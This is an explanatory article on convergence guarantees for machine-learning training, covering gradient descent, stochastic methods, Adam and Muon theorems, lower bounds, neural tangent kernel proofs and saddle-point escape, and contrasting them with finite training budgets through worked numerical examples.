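# Does training reach its intended optimum? Convergence guarantees and finite budgets

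## What it means for training to converge

Training a machine learning system means repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, to make it better at a task. Improvement is measured by a score called the objective, which is either a loss that training is meant to lower or a reward or fitness that it is meant to raise. An optimum is the best value the objective can take, or a setting of the weights that reaches that value.

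Mathematicians have proved many theorems showing that a training procedure reaches an optimum, or at least gets ever closer to one, if it runs forever. In practice, developers stop training when they exhaust their budget of compute, data or trials, or when the training curve looks flat. People still reason about trained systems from the infinite case. For example, they argue that because training favours whatever earns the most reward, the finished system will pursue reward. Whether such an inference holds depends on what converges, what it converges to, and how long that takes.

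### How training changes a system

Gradient descent is the simplest procedure. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent computes the gradient at the current weights and takes a step the opposite way:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \alpha \nabla L(w_k)$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the step size, or learning rate. For the loss $L(w) = w^2$, whose slope is $2w$, a step size of 0.1 takes a weight of 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.64, cutting the distance to the minimum by a fifth each time. A step size of 1.1 takes it to −1.2 and then to 1.44, and the run diverges. The rule uses only the slope at the current weight. Weissmann (2026) points out in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* that the iteration moves in the downhill direction whatever the loss looks like elsewhere.

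Computing the full gradient means going through every training example, which takes too much computation to do at each step when there are billions of them. Stochastic gradient descent draws one example, or a small batch, at random and uses the gradient of the loss on that draw. A single step may point the wrong way, but the average gradient over all possible draws equals the full gradient, so Weissmann treats the method as gradient descent with zero-mean noise. Nearly all large neural networks are trained with some variant of stochastic gradient descent.

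In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most total reward, without being given the right answers. Its policy, usually a neural network, assigns a probability to each available action. After the policy acts, the environment or a grader returns a reward, and an update raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than usual and lowers the probability of the others. When the agent is a language model, its actions are the pieces of text it writes. An action that the policy never tries earns no reward, so no update can reinforce it. The agent therefore needs to explore, which means trying actions whose reward is still unknown.

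Evolutionary search does not use gradients. The textbook example is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which has one parent and one child at each step (*Theory of Stochastic Drift*, 2024). It starts from a random string of $n$ bits, copies it while flipping each bit with probability $1/n$, replaces the original with the copy if the copy's fitness is no worse, and repeats. Evolution strategies apply a similar idea to a network's weights. They add random noise to several copies of the weights, score each copy, and shift the weights towards the copies that did better. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports the first successful use of such a method on all the weights of language models with billions of parameters, a task usually done with reinforcement learning.

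### Four things "the optimum" can name

Convergence can refer to four different targets. The first is the intended optimum, the behaviour developers want. They then write down an objective, and the second target is the minimum of its expected risk, the average loss over all the data the system could ever meet. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) presents the weights that minimise this risk as the ideal choice, but nobody can compute it because nobody knows the full distribution of the data. Training therefore lowers the empirical risk, the average loss on the examples at hand, whose global minimum is the third target. The fourth is a stationary point, any setting of the weights where the gradient is zero. It may be a global minimum, a local minimum (the best point only in its own neighbourhood), a maximum or a saddle point. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations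 of Deep Learning*, gives the example of $x^3$, which has zero slope at zero but keeps falling to the left.

All four can differ in a system with a single weight. Suppose a shop wants a screen that shows customers the average waiting time, which is 8 minutes. The shop trains the system on the times that customers report. Customers exaggerate, so the average report among everyone who might answer is 10 minutes. The training set holds three reports of 9, 12 and 15 minutes. The system displays $u^3$, where $u$ is its weight, and the loss is the average squared difference between the display and the reports.

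The intended reading is 8 minutes, but squared error is smallest at the mean. The expected risk, which covers all possible data, is therefore lowest when the screen reads 10. The training loss has its global optimum at a reading of 12, where the loss is 6. Its slope, $6u^2(u^3 - 12)$, is zero there and also at $u = 0$, a stationary point where the screen reads 0 and the loss is 150.

Gradient descent can end up at $u = 0$. From $u = -0.5$ with a step size of 0.001, every step moves $u$ upwards, but the factor $u^2$ in the gradient shrinks the steps as $u$ nears zero, and $u$ never crosses it. After 1,000 steps, $u$ is about −0.013, the loss has fallen from 153 to 150, and the loss curve is flat. Every start between −3 and 0 leads to $u = 0$, but a start at +0.5 leads to $u = 12$. Weissmann states the well-known result that gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a strict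 saddle, a saddle point where the loss curves downward in at least one direction. That result does not apply here because the curvature at $u = 0$ is zero.

Theorists have standard names for some of these gaps. *Stop Wasting My Gradients* (2015), following Bottou and Bousquet, separates the estimation error, which comes from having only finitely many examples, from the optimisation error, which comes from solving the training problem inexactly. A third term, the approximation error, depends on which functions the model can represent. In the shop example, the step from 10 to 12 is estimation error and the step from 12 to 0 is optimisation error. When computing time is limited, reducing one leaves less time to reduce the other, because the same hour can go to new examples or to another pass over old ones. The difference between 8 and 10 is none of these errors. It arises because the shop wrote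 down the wrong objective, so neither more reports of the same kind nor longer training would reduce it.

### What settles, and what may keep moving

In mathematics, a sequence converges if its distance to some limit shrinks to zero. The limit need not be the best point or the only possible one. The run that started at −0.5 converges at a reading of zero minutes, where its loss and weight settle and its gradient vanishes. A run can get stuck at a local minimum in a similar way. Weissmann proves a "capture theorem" showing that, under suitable conditions, once gradient descent comes close enough to an isolated local minimum, it stays nearby and converges to it, even if there are better minima elsewhere.

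People usually say a training run has converged when the loss has stopped falling, but the weights may still be changing. For example, with a single weight $w$ and the loss $e^{-w}$, the loss approaches zero as $w$ grows but never reaches it. If the steps are very small, gradient descent follows $dw/dt = e^{-w}$, and the solution starting from $w = 0$ is $w = \ln(1+t)$. The loss and the size of the gradient both equal $1/(1+t)$, so they go to zero while the weight grows without bound.

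An ordinary classifier's loss can converge while its weights grow without limit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss and similar losses on data whose two classes a straight boundary can separate perfectly. They proved that after $t$ steps of gradient descent the loss is at most a constant times $1/t$, while the weights grow in proportion to $\log t$. The direction of the weights still converges, and it determines the classifier's decisions, since doubling every weight changes none of them. The limiting direction is the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples. For almost all datasets, the distance to it shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, far more slowly than the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes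 late training in this setting as a growing norm combined with a slow rotation towards that separator.

Even where finite optima exist, proving that the loss converges does not prove that the weights do. If many settings of the weights share the lowest loss, the weights could in principle drift among them forever. Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a faster variant of gradient descent introduced in 1983, reduces the error in the loss in proportion to $1/k^2$ after $k$ steps on smooth convex functions (bowl-shaped ones, on which every local minimum is global). It was not known whether its weights also settle on one minimum until Jang and Ryu (2025) proved that they do, with heavy assistance from ChatGPT, in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*.

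The size of the gradient is a poor gauge of progress in large networks, although theorists working on non-convex losses often count a run as successful once the gradient is small. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) found that the gradient shrank under the better optimisers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and with the language model BERT. With GPT-2 it hardly fell, and on the larger image set ImageNet it rose, although the optimisers were still making steady progress in both cases. A flat loss curve does not imply that training has reached a stationary point either. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, found weights still travelling long distances through flat regions.

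With stochastic gradient descent, the distribution of a weight can settle even if the weight itself keeps moving. Suppose the shop's system stores its estimate directly as a weight $w$, and each step uses one of the three reports at random with a step size of 0.05. Each step then replaces $w$ by $0.9w + 0.1y$, where $y$ is the report just drawn. Because the reports differ, $w$ keeps changing, but its distribution settles around 12 with a standard deviation of about 0.56. *Coupling-based Convergence Diagnostic and Stepsize Scheme for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) describes how, under suitable conditions, weights trained with a constant step size approach a stationary distribution exponentially fast, with larger steps getting there sooner but leaving a larger error. It proposes starting with large steps and reducing them once the distribution has settled. In deep networks, the weights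 may not settle even into a single distribution, but *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) argues that some quantities computed from the network's outputs can still settle in distribution.

In evolutionary search, the usual sign of convergence is that the best solution found so far has stopped improving. The (1+1) algorithm never accepts a worse string, so its fitness either rises or stays level, and a level stretch is weak evidence of convergence. Suppose 999 of 1,000 bits are right on OneMax, a test function that counts the 1-bits in a string. The next step reaches the optimum only if it flips the last wrong bit and no other, which has a probability of about 1 in 2,700. Fitness therefore typically stays level for thousands of steps just before the run reaches the optimum.

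### Guarantees, rates and waiting times

The result on strict saddles is an asymptotic guarantee, meaning that it proves what happens as the number of steps grows without bound. Weissmann notes that it does not establish how long gradient descent needs to leave the neighbourhood of a saddle, and a run with limited time may spend all of it there.

A convergence rate is an upper bound on the error that remains after a given number of steps, so an actual run may do better. On smooth convex functions, the error after $k$ steps is at most a constant times $1/k$ for plain gradient descent and a constant times $1/k^2$ for Nesterov's method.

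A hitting time is the number of steps or evaluations a search takes to first find a solution of a stated quality. For a random search this number is random, so theorems usually concern its average. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* proves that the (1+1) algorithm finds the best string on OneMax in an expected number of steps that grows no faster than $n \log n$. But *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026) analyses another function, on which the same algorithm's expected time grows exponentially in $n$.

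How much a bare asymptotic guarantee leaves open is easy to work out. Suppose the errors of three procedures after $t$ steps are exactly $1/t$, $1/\sqrt{t}$ and $1/\ln t$. All three errors go to zero, so all three procedures have the same asymptotic guarantee. Solving for $t$ gives the steps that each one needs:

| Error to reach | Error $1/t$ | Error $1/\sqrt{t}$ | Error $1/\ln t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
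| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | about 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 400 | about 490 million |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ |

Halving the error doubles the number of steps in the $1/t$ column, quadruples it in the $1/\sqrt{t}$ column, and squares it in the $1/\ln t$ column. A machine that had taken $10^{18}$ steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed roughly $4 \times 10^{35}$ steps, less than a ten-millionth of the number in the bottom right entry.

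Soudry and colleagues found that the direction of a classifier's weights approaches its limit at the rate of the logarithmic curve, constants aside, while the loss in the same runs falls like $1/t$. By the time the direction was within 0.01 of its limit, the loss would be around $10^{-43}$, and anyone watching the loss would have stopped the run long before.

Constants can matter as much as the shape of the curve. If the error is $1{,}000{,}000/t$ instead of $1/t$, reaching 0.01 takes 100 million steps instead of 100, although both errors are $O(1/t)$. A developer needs to compare the budget with the hitting time for the required quality, constants included. With a budget of a million steps, the procedures in the table finish with errors of 0.000001, 0.001 and 0.07.

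## What the theorems for gradient-based training guarantee

The oldest of these guarantees comes from *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951), which considers an experimenter who wants to find the input level at which the average response equals some target, but who sees only one noisy response at a time. For example, a biologist may want the dose at which half of all subjects respond, when each trial shows only whether one subject did. Robbins and Monro's rule lowers the level after a response above the target, raises it after one below it, and makes smaller changes as the trials go on. Stochastic gradient descent follows the same rule, with the noisy gradient as the response and zero as the target.

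### Step sizes and the infinite tail

Robbins and Monro proved that the level converges to the right one from any start, given some restrictions on the responses and on the step sizes $\alpha_k$. Textbooks now usually state the step-size conditions as

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\alpha_k=\infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\alpha_k^2<\infty$$

Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, the run can cover any distance, however far from the optimum it starts. The finite sum of their squares limits the accumulated noise. Steps of $1/k$ meet both conditions. A constant step size breaks the condition on the squares, and steps of $1/k^2$ break the condition on the sum, since they add up to only about 1.64. For a smooth non-convex loss with limited noise, *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* derives a weaker conclusion from the same conditions: however long training has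 run, the expected squared gradient will still come arbitrarily close to zero later. *New Convergence Aspects of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2018) drops the condition on the squares and proves convergence, under its own assumptions, for steps that shrink to zero and have an infinite sum.

Both conditions depend only on the infinite tail of the step-size sequence, because any finite number of steps adds only a finite amount to each sum. If a run stopped after a million steps of any size, both conditions would hold if the later steps had followed $1/k$. If the later steps had stayed constant, the sum of squares would be infinite, and if they had followed $1/k^2$, the sum of the steps would be finite. A finite run therefore can't satisfy or violate the conditions, and they give no reason to think that a model whose training stopped after a million steps is close to an optimum.

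A schedule that meets both conditions can still be useless at any realistic length. Suppose the step size is $1/k$ and the slope is always 1. After $T$ steps the weight has moved about $\ln T + 0.58$, which is 14.4 units after a million steps, and it needs about $3 \times 10^{21}$ steps to move 50 units. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* describes a one-variable quadratic on which a run without noise is still more than 0.01 from the minimum after a billion steps, because an overestimate of the curvature made the steps too short. For example, with the loss $w^2/10$ and steps of $1/k$ from $w = 1$, each step multiplies $w$ by $1 - 1/(5k)$, which leaves it at about 0.014 after a billion steps. Steps five times as long would have reached the minimum on the first step. *Fast Compute for ML Optimization* (2026) attributes the practical difficulty to constants that the conditions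 leave unspecified and that differ from problem to problem, since steps that are too large make the run diverge and steps that are too small make it stagnate.

### What a finite run must achieve

To bound what happens in $T$ steps, theorists need an assumption about how sharply the loss can bend. The usual one is smoothness, which means that some constant $L$ exists such that moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes the gradient by at most $Ld$. (From here on $f$ is the loss, because $L$ is the standard symbol for this constant.) The loss at a new point $w'$ then cannot exceed a parabola drawn from the old point $w$:

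$$f(w') \le f(w) + \nabla f(w)^{\top}(w'-w) + \tfrac{L}{2}\|w'-w\|^2$$

Now take a gradient step of size $1/L$, so that $w' - w = -\nabla f(w)/L$. The middle term becomes $-\|\nabla f(w)\|^2/L$ and the last becomes $+\|\nabla f(w)\|^2/(2L)$, which leaves

$$f(w_{k+1}) \le f(w_k) - \frac{\|\nabla f(w_k)\|^2}{2L}$$

Every step therefore lowers the loss by at least the squared gradient divided by $2L$. Over the whole run the loss cannot fall by more than $f_0 - f_*$, the gap between its starting value and its lowest possible value, so the squared gradients of all $T$ steps add up to at most $2L(f_0 - f_*)$. The smallest of them is no larger than their average:

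$$\min_{k<T}\|\nabla f(w_k)\|^2 \le \frac{2L(f_0-f_*)}{T}$$

This bound applies to a finite run, and all its constants are explicit. If $L = 100$ and the starting gap is 10, the right-hand side is $2{,}000/T$, so 20 million steps are enough to guarantee a gradient norm of at most 0.01 at some step.

### The cost of noise

With noisy gradients, a constant step size leaves some error that never goes away. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the noise and write $\Delta$ for $f_0 - f_*$. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* proves that after $K$ steps of size $\alpha$ the average squared gradient is, in expectation, at most

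$$\alpha L\sigma^2 + \frac{2\Delta}{K\alpha}$$

More steps shrink only the term with $K$ in it. To bring the average squared gradient down to $\varepsilon^2$, one can give each term half of that allowance. The noise term then requires $\alpha = \varepsilon^2/(2L\sigma^2)$, and substituting this into the other term gives $K = 8\Delta L\sigma^2/\varepsilon^4$. With the same $L$ and $\Delta$ as before and a variance of 1, the two guarantees compare as follows:

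| Gradient norm to reach | Steps with exact gradients | Noisy gradient samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200,000 | $8 \times 10^{7}$ |
| 0.01 | $2 \times 10^{7}$ | $8 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 0.001 | $2 \times 10^{9}$ | $8 \times 10^{15}$ |

Larger batches do not change the right-hand column while noise dominates. Averaging over $b$ examples divides both the variance and the number of steps by $b$, but each step uses $b$ samples, so the total number of samples stays the same.

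No method can do better on these assumptions alone. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, proved that for every algorithm that uses only noisy gradients there are smooth losses on which it needs at least a constant times $\Delta L\sigma^2/\varepsilon^4$ samples. On their hard loss, an algorithm has to find about $\Delta L/\varepsilon^2$ coordinates, one after another, before the gradient becomes small. Even an exact gradient reveals at most one new coordinate at a time, and the noise hides it so that each sample shows it only with a probability of about $\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$. Each coordinate therefore takes about $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples to find, and multiplying by the number of coordinates gives the bound. About $1/\varepsilon^3$ samples are enough if the gradient on each individual example also varies smoothly, in a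 mean-square sense, and the algorithm can evaluate the same example at two settings of the weights. For convex losses the figure is about $1/\varepsilon^2$.

These bounds apply to an average over the training run or to its best step, but developers usually keep the last weights. This difference matters in the worst case. *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points with Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019) proves that if a fixed rule, such as "take the last step", chooses which weights to keep, no useful bound on the gradient at those weights can hold for every number of weights.

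### A small gradient is not a low loss

A run can satisfy the descent bound by a wide margin and still end far from the global minimum, as the shop's run from $u = -0.5$ did when it stalled near a reading of zero minutes. For steps shorter than $1/L$, the bound becomes $2(f_0 - f_*)/(\alpha T)$. With 1,000 steps of size 0.001, a starting loss of 153 and a lowest possible loss of 6, it guarantees a squared gradient of at most 294 somewhere in the run. At the last step the squared gradient was below 0.0002, more than a million times smaller than the bound, but the loss was still 144 above the global minimum.

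When the loss is close to its minimum $f_*$, the gradient must be small. A gradient step of size $1/L$ cannot take the loss below $f_*$, so the squared gradient is at most $2L$ times the gap between the loss and $f_*$. But the gradient can also be small far above the minimum, even when the loss has no bad stationary points. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017) discusses the Chebyshev-Rosenbrock function, which has a single stationary point but also has places where the gradient is tiny and the loss is well above its minimum.

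Theorists settle for guaranteeing small gradients because stronger guarantees are too hard to obtain in general. Arjevani and colleagues note that finding even an approximate global minimum of an arbitrary non-convex function is intractable, as is checking whether a given point is a local minimum. A guarantee about the loss itself requires a further assumption relating the loss to the gradient.

### Two routes to a global minimum

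One such assumption is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, named after two mathematicians. It requires a constant $\mu > 0$ such that, at every setting of the weights,

$$\|\nabla f(w)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,(f(w)-f_*)$$

The gradient can then vanish only where the loss is at its global minimum. Putting the condition into the one-step inequality above gives

$$f(w_{k+1})-f_* \le \left(1-\frac{\mu}{L}\right)(f(w_k)-f_*)$$

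so every step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. If $L/\mu$ is 100, about 690 steps cut the gap by a factor of a thousand. If $L/\mu$ is $10^8$, the same guarantee needs about 700 million steps. Noise again leaves a floor. With steps of size $\alpha$, the bound on the expected gap settles at $\alpha L\sigma^2/(2\mu)$.

Strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola, always satisfy the condition, and some non-convex losses do too. The shop's loss does not, because its gradient is zero at $u = 0$, where the gap is 144. For a neural network, proving that the condition holds is difficult.

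Very wide networks provide a way to prove it. Suppose a network makes an error $e_i$ on each of $n$ training examples and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Let $J$ be the table of how strongly each of the $n$ outputs responds to each weight. The gradient of the loss is then $J^{\top}e$ up to its sign, so

$$\|\nabla f\|^2 = e^{\top}JJ^{\top}e \ge \lambda\|e\|^2 = 2\lambda f$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the $n \times n$ matrix $JJ^{\top}$, known as the neural tangent kernel. When $\lambda$ is positive, this is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality with $\mu = \lambda$ and a lowest loss of zero.

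The kernel changes as the weights change, so the proof must also show that $\lambda$ stays away from zero during training. A very wide layer makes this possible because each neuron has to move only a little for the outputs to change by the required amount, so the kernel hardly changes. The proof limits how far the weights can move from their random starting point before the loss reaches its target, and shows that $\lambda$ stays positive everywhere within that distance.

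These proofs require enormous widths. Roy and Chakraborty (2026), in *Training-Loss Guarantees for Muon with Finite-Step Newton–Schulz Orthogonalization*, tabulate earlier results alongside their own for Muon, an optimiser that developers now use for large language models. Du and colleagues (2018) proved that gradient descent drives the training loss of a two-layer network to zero if the width is of order $n^6$. Arora and colleagues (2019) needed $n^7$, and Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2019), who allowed deeper networks, needed $n^{24}$. The table below evaluates only the power of $n$ and omits all other factors.

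| Result | Power of $n$ | 20 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and Chakraborty | $n^5$ | 3.2 million | $10^{15}$ |
| Du and colleagues | $n^6$ | 64 million | $10^{18}$ |
| Arora and colleagues | $n^7$ | 1.3 billion | $10^{21}$ |
| Allen-Zhu, Li and Song | $n^{24}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{31}$ | $10^{72}$ |

Du and colleagues' result requires $10^{18}$ neurons for 1,000 examples. Kimi K2, a language model trained with a variant of Muon, has about $10^{12}$ weights in total. The omitted factors increase the required width further. Roy and Chakraborty calculate that their theorem requires a width of $2 \times 10^{27}$ for 20 examples.

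Practical networks fall outside this regime. A network that stays near its starting point behaves like a linear model built on the features given by its random initial weights. Networks of ordinary width move their weights far enough to change those features, and once the kernel changes substantially, the proof no longer bounds $\lambda$. Qi (2026), in *Conjugate Learning Theory*, counts the kernel theory's difficulty in capturing how finite-width networks train as a major limitation.

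The other reason is that the kernel has one row per training output, but its rank cannot exceed the number of weights. If there are more outputs than weights, as there usually are when a language model trains on trillions of words, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue over the whole training set is exactly zero and the inequality provides no guarantee.

### What the 2026 theorems add

Much of the older theory concerns plain gradient descent, which few developers of large models use. Adam, long the standard choice, adjusts the step for each weight using running averages of its past gradients and their squares. In *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods*, Ibragimov and Jentzen (2026) cover Adam and ten other optimisers with one theorem. They prove that the weights converge to a single stationary point if the weights stay bounded throughout the run and the loss satisfies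 the Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz condition. This condition is a local relative of the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition that compares the loss with its value at a nearby stationary point instead of at the global minimum. Fully connected networks with GELU, a common smooth activation, satisfy it.

The step sizes must shrink in proportion to $n^{-\nu}$ after $n$ steps, where $\nu$ is above 3/4 and at most 1. The loss then approaches its limit at least as fast as a constant divided by $\sum_{j\le n} j^{-\nu}$. With $\nu = 1$, that sum grows like $\ln n$. With $\nu = 0.8$, it grows like $5n^{0.2}$, so halving the error bound takes 32 times as many steps. The theorem proves that the constant exists for each run but doesn't give its value, so nobody can calculate in advance how many steps are needed.

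Real training uses GELU and Adam, but it breaks other assumptions of the theorem. The theorem allows errors in the gradient only if they shrink with the step size, whereas the noise from small random batches persists. The theorem also assumes that the weights stay bounded throughout the run. This fails for the classifiers on separable data studied by Soudry and colleagues, whose weights grow without limit.

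Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. It keeps a running average of the matrix's gradients, called momentum, and reshapes this average so that its singular values, the factors by which it stretches different directions, become roughly equal. Practical versions approximate this reshaping by applying a fixed polynomial five times, a procedure called Newton-Schulz iteration. Earlier proofs often assumed the exact reshaping.

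Li and Tan (2026), in *Last-Iterate Stationarity of Muon with Finitely Many Newton-Schulz Iterations*, analyse the practical version of Muon and study the gradient at the last step instead of an average over steps. They show that on the loss $w^2/2$ with exact gradients, Muon can jump forever between two points on either side of the minimum, because its step has the same length however small the gradient is. Implementations add a small positive number to a denominator, which shrinks the steps near a stationary point. Li and Tan prove that the gradient at the last step goes to zero with this safeguard, exact gradients and a small enough constant step size.

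Li and Tan's condition allows only very short steps. If the safeguard is $10^{-7}$, the momentum coefficient is 0.95 and $L$ is 1, it limits the step size to less than $3 \times 10^{-12}$. They describe the condition as possibly conservative, and their analysis of a quadratic shows that, at this momentum, a run that starts close enough to the minimum still converges with steps more than 2,000 times longer.

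With persistent noise, Li and Tan prove that fixed settings can fail to converge even with the safeguard. Convergence returns if the step size decays and the momentum coefficient rises towards 1 on a matching schedule. Even then, the theorem cannot guarantee a rate of the form $t^{-\nu}$ at every late step, because they construct a smooth loss whose slope has increasingly rare bumps. The $k$-th bump has height $1/k$, and the run reaches it only after a number of steps that grows at least like $e^{k^2/5}$. They do prove a rate for all but a vanishing share of steps. In the noisy case with the safeguard, this rate is close to $t^{-1/8}$, so making the gradient ten times smaller takes about 100 million times as many steps.

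Other work from the same year reaches more familiar rates by guaranteeing only stationarity. *Convergence of Practical Muon* (2026) includes weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero, and bounds the expected gradient by a constant times $T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ noisy steps. Reducing this bound to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ steps, as in ordinary stochastic gradient descent. *Muon with Finite Newton-Schulz* (2026) drops the smoothness assumption and finds that stopping the polynomial iteration early smooths the update enough to permit a guarantee of stationarity.

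Smoothness is a stronger assumption than it looks, because Li and Tan require a single $L$ for all possible weights. The shop's loss has no such constant because its second derivative, $30u^4 - 144u$, grows without bound. It is about 2,000 at $u = 3$ and 300,000 at $u = 10$. Deep networks multiply weights from different layers together, which produces the same kind of growth. A constant may still exist on the region that a particular run visits, but relying on it requires showing that the run stays there.

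Among these results for Muon, only Roy and Chakraborty's theorem guarantees a low loss. It bounds the number of steps until the training loss first reaches a chosen target $\varepsilon$, and the bound grows like $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The theorem covers a two-layer network in which only the first layer learns, with every example used at every step, a squared loss and the enormous width described above, a setting that has little in common with language-model training beyond the optimiser.

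### Worst cases and typical cases

These theorems state sufficient conditions, so training may still work where the conditions fail. Roy and Chakraborty's experiments support this. On their 20 examples, they trained networks with widths between 64 and 2,000, at least $10^{24}$ times narrower than the theorem requires. All 30 runs reached the target loss of 0.01 in fewer than 730,000 steps, compared with the theorem's upper bound of 160 million. The mechanism behind the proof also held. The proof needs the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to stay at or above half its reference value, and it never fell below 0.82 of that value.

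The lower bounds also need to be read with caution. The hard losses that Arjevani and colleagues construct have more dimensions as the target gradient shrinks, and their noise falls only on the coordinate the algorithm needs next. There is no evidence that training on photographs or text produces such a loss. Their result shows that smoothness and bounded noise alone cannot guarantee faster training, but it does not determine how fast training goes on losses with more structure. Qi observes that stochastic gradient descent keeps finding low training losses in large networks, which classical theory does not explain.

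This defence is sound, but when a network trains well outside a theorem's conditions, the evidence that it did so is the measured loss, and the theorem adds no confidence. Measurement was enough for Roy and Chakraborty because a squared loss cannot go below zero, so a loss of 0.01 showed that each run's loss was within 0.01 of the global minimum. Nobody knows the lowest training loss that a language model's architecture could reach, so its loss curve shows how far the loss has fallen but not how far it still is from the optimum.

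## Guaranteed outcomes that take too long to reach

Theorists have worked out what some training procedures would reach if run without limit, and how long they would take to get there. The time needed can be far longer than any budget allows.

### Leaving saddle points

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved the result Weissmann states, that gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a strict saddle. One of their examples is the loss $x^2/2 + y^4/4 - y^2/2$, which has minima at $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ and a saddle at the origin. With step size $\alpha$, each step near the saddle multiplies $x$ by $1 - \alpha$ and $y$ by about $1 + \alpha$. Only runs that start on the line $y = 0$ converge to the saddle, and a random start has zero probability of landing on it.

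The general proof works the same way. Near a strict saddle, the points from which gradient descent converges to it lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space, so the surface has zero volume. A run from further away can converge to the saddle only by landing on this surface at some step. If the step size is below $1/L$, the update is invertible and its inverse maps sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume, so the starting points that lead to the surface also have zero volume. Gradient descent therefore converges to a local minimum from almost every starting point, provided it converges at all and every saddle is strict. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends the result to several other gradient methods, and *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020) extends it to stochastic gradient descent.

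One saddle rarely delays a run for long. In the example above with $\alpha = 0.1$, $y$ grows by a factor of about 1.1 per step while it is small, so it grows a millionfold in about 145 steps. The run would stay near the saddle for a billion steps only if its random start landed in an extremely thin band around the line $y = 0$.

A series of saddles can take much longer to escape. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, constructed a loss in $d$ dimensions on which a run passes $d$ saddles before it reaches a minimum. At the first saddle, the loss curves downward along the first coordinate and upward along all the others, so the first coordinate grows while the others shrink towards zero. Once the first coordinate has moved far enough, it settles in a valley, and the loss starts to curve downward along the second coordinate. The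 second coordinate shrank throughout the run's time at the first saddle, so it needs longer to grow back. The third coordinate shrinks at both saddles and needs longer still.

Suppose every coordinate starts at 0.1. Each step multiplies the escaping coordinate by 1.1 and the waiting ones by 0.8, and the run leaves a saddle when the escaping coordinate reaches 1. In exact arithmetic, the waiting times are as follows:

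| Saddle | Steps to leave it | Total steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 83 | 108 |
| 3 | 278 | 386 |
| 4 | 928 | 1,314 |
| 10 | 1.3 million | 1.8 million |
| 20 | 220 billion | 320 billion |

The total number of steps more than triples with each saddle. Du and colleagues join the pieces of their loss smoothly and mirror it along every axis, so a run can start anywhere in a cube around the first saddle. They prove that gradient descent with any step size up to $1/L$ stays at least a fixed distance from every local minimum for a number of steps that grows exponentially with $d$. The smoothness constants of the loss grow only polynomially with $d$, so extreme curvature does not explain the delay.

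Adding noise to gradient descent removes this delay. Perturbed gradient descent, which Jin and colleagues analysed in 2017, moves the weights by a small random amount when the gradient is small, unless it has done so recently. This displacement moves a waiting coordinate away from zero again, however close to zero it has shrunk. If each displacement put the next coordinate at 0.001, escaping each saddle in the example would take about 73 steps, and escaping twenty would take fewer than 1,500 instead of 320 billion. Du and colleagues prove that, on their loss, the perturbed method comes within any distance $\varepsilon$ of a local minimum in a number of steps polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1 - e^{-d}$.

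On a real computer, plain gradient descent can do worse than the theorem predicts. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, arranges the saddles like a staircase in two dimensions. In simulations with nine saddles, plain gradient descent eventually got stuck permanently, because rounding in one coordinate had placed the run exactly on the line that leads into a saddle. A version with random noise at every step reached the global minimum. The run in the table would also get stuck. When it leaves the fifth saddle, its sixth coordinate should be about $10^{-429}$, too small for standard 64-bit arithmetic to represent. Lee and colleagues' theorem excludes only a set of starting points with zero probability, but rounding can move an ordinary run onto those points.

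Stochastic gradient descent gets noise from sampling examples, but Lee and colleagues note that this noise often varies too little in some directions for the older escape proofs to apply. Du and colleagues expect that stochastic gradient descent can still take exponential time in the worst case, but that noise with some minimum variance in every direction would prevent this.

None of this shows that such chains of saddles occur in neural network training. Du and colleagues designed their loss to be hard, and its minima lie outside the region where runs start. They also note that when gradient descent is used to find the square root of a matrix, it stays away from all saddles if it starts from a reasonable random point. But their result does show that, in general, we can't conclude that a particular run has got past the saddles just because gradient descent almost surely avoids them.

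### Reinforcing an action that the policy rarely takes

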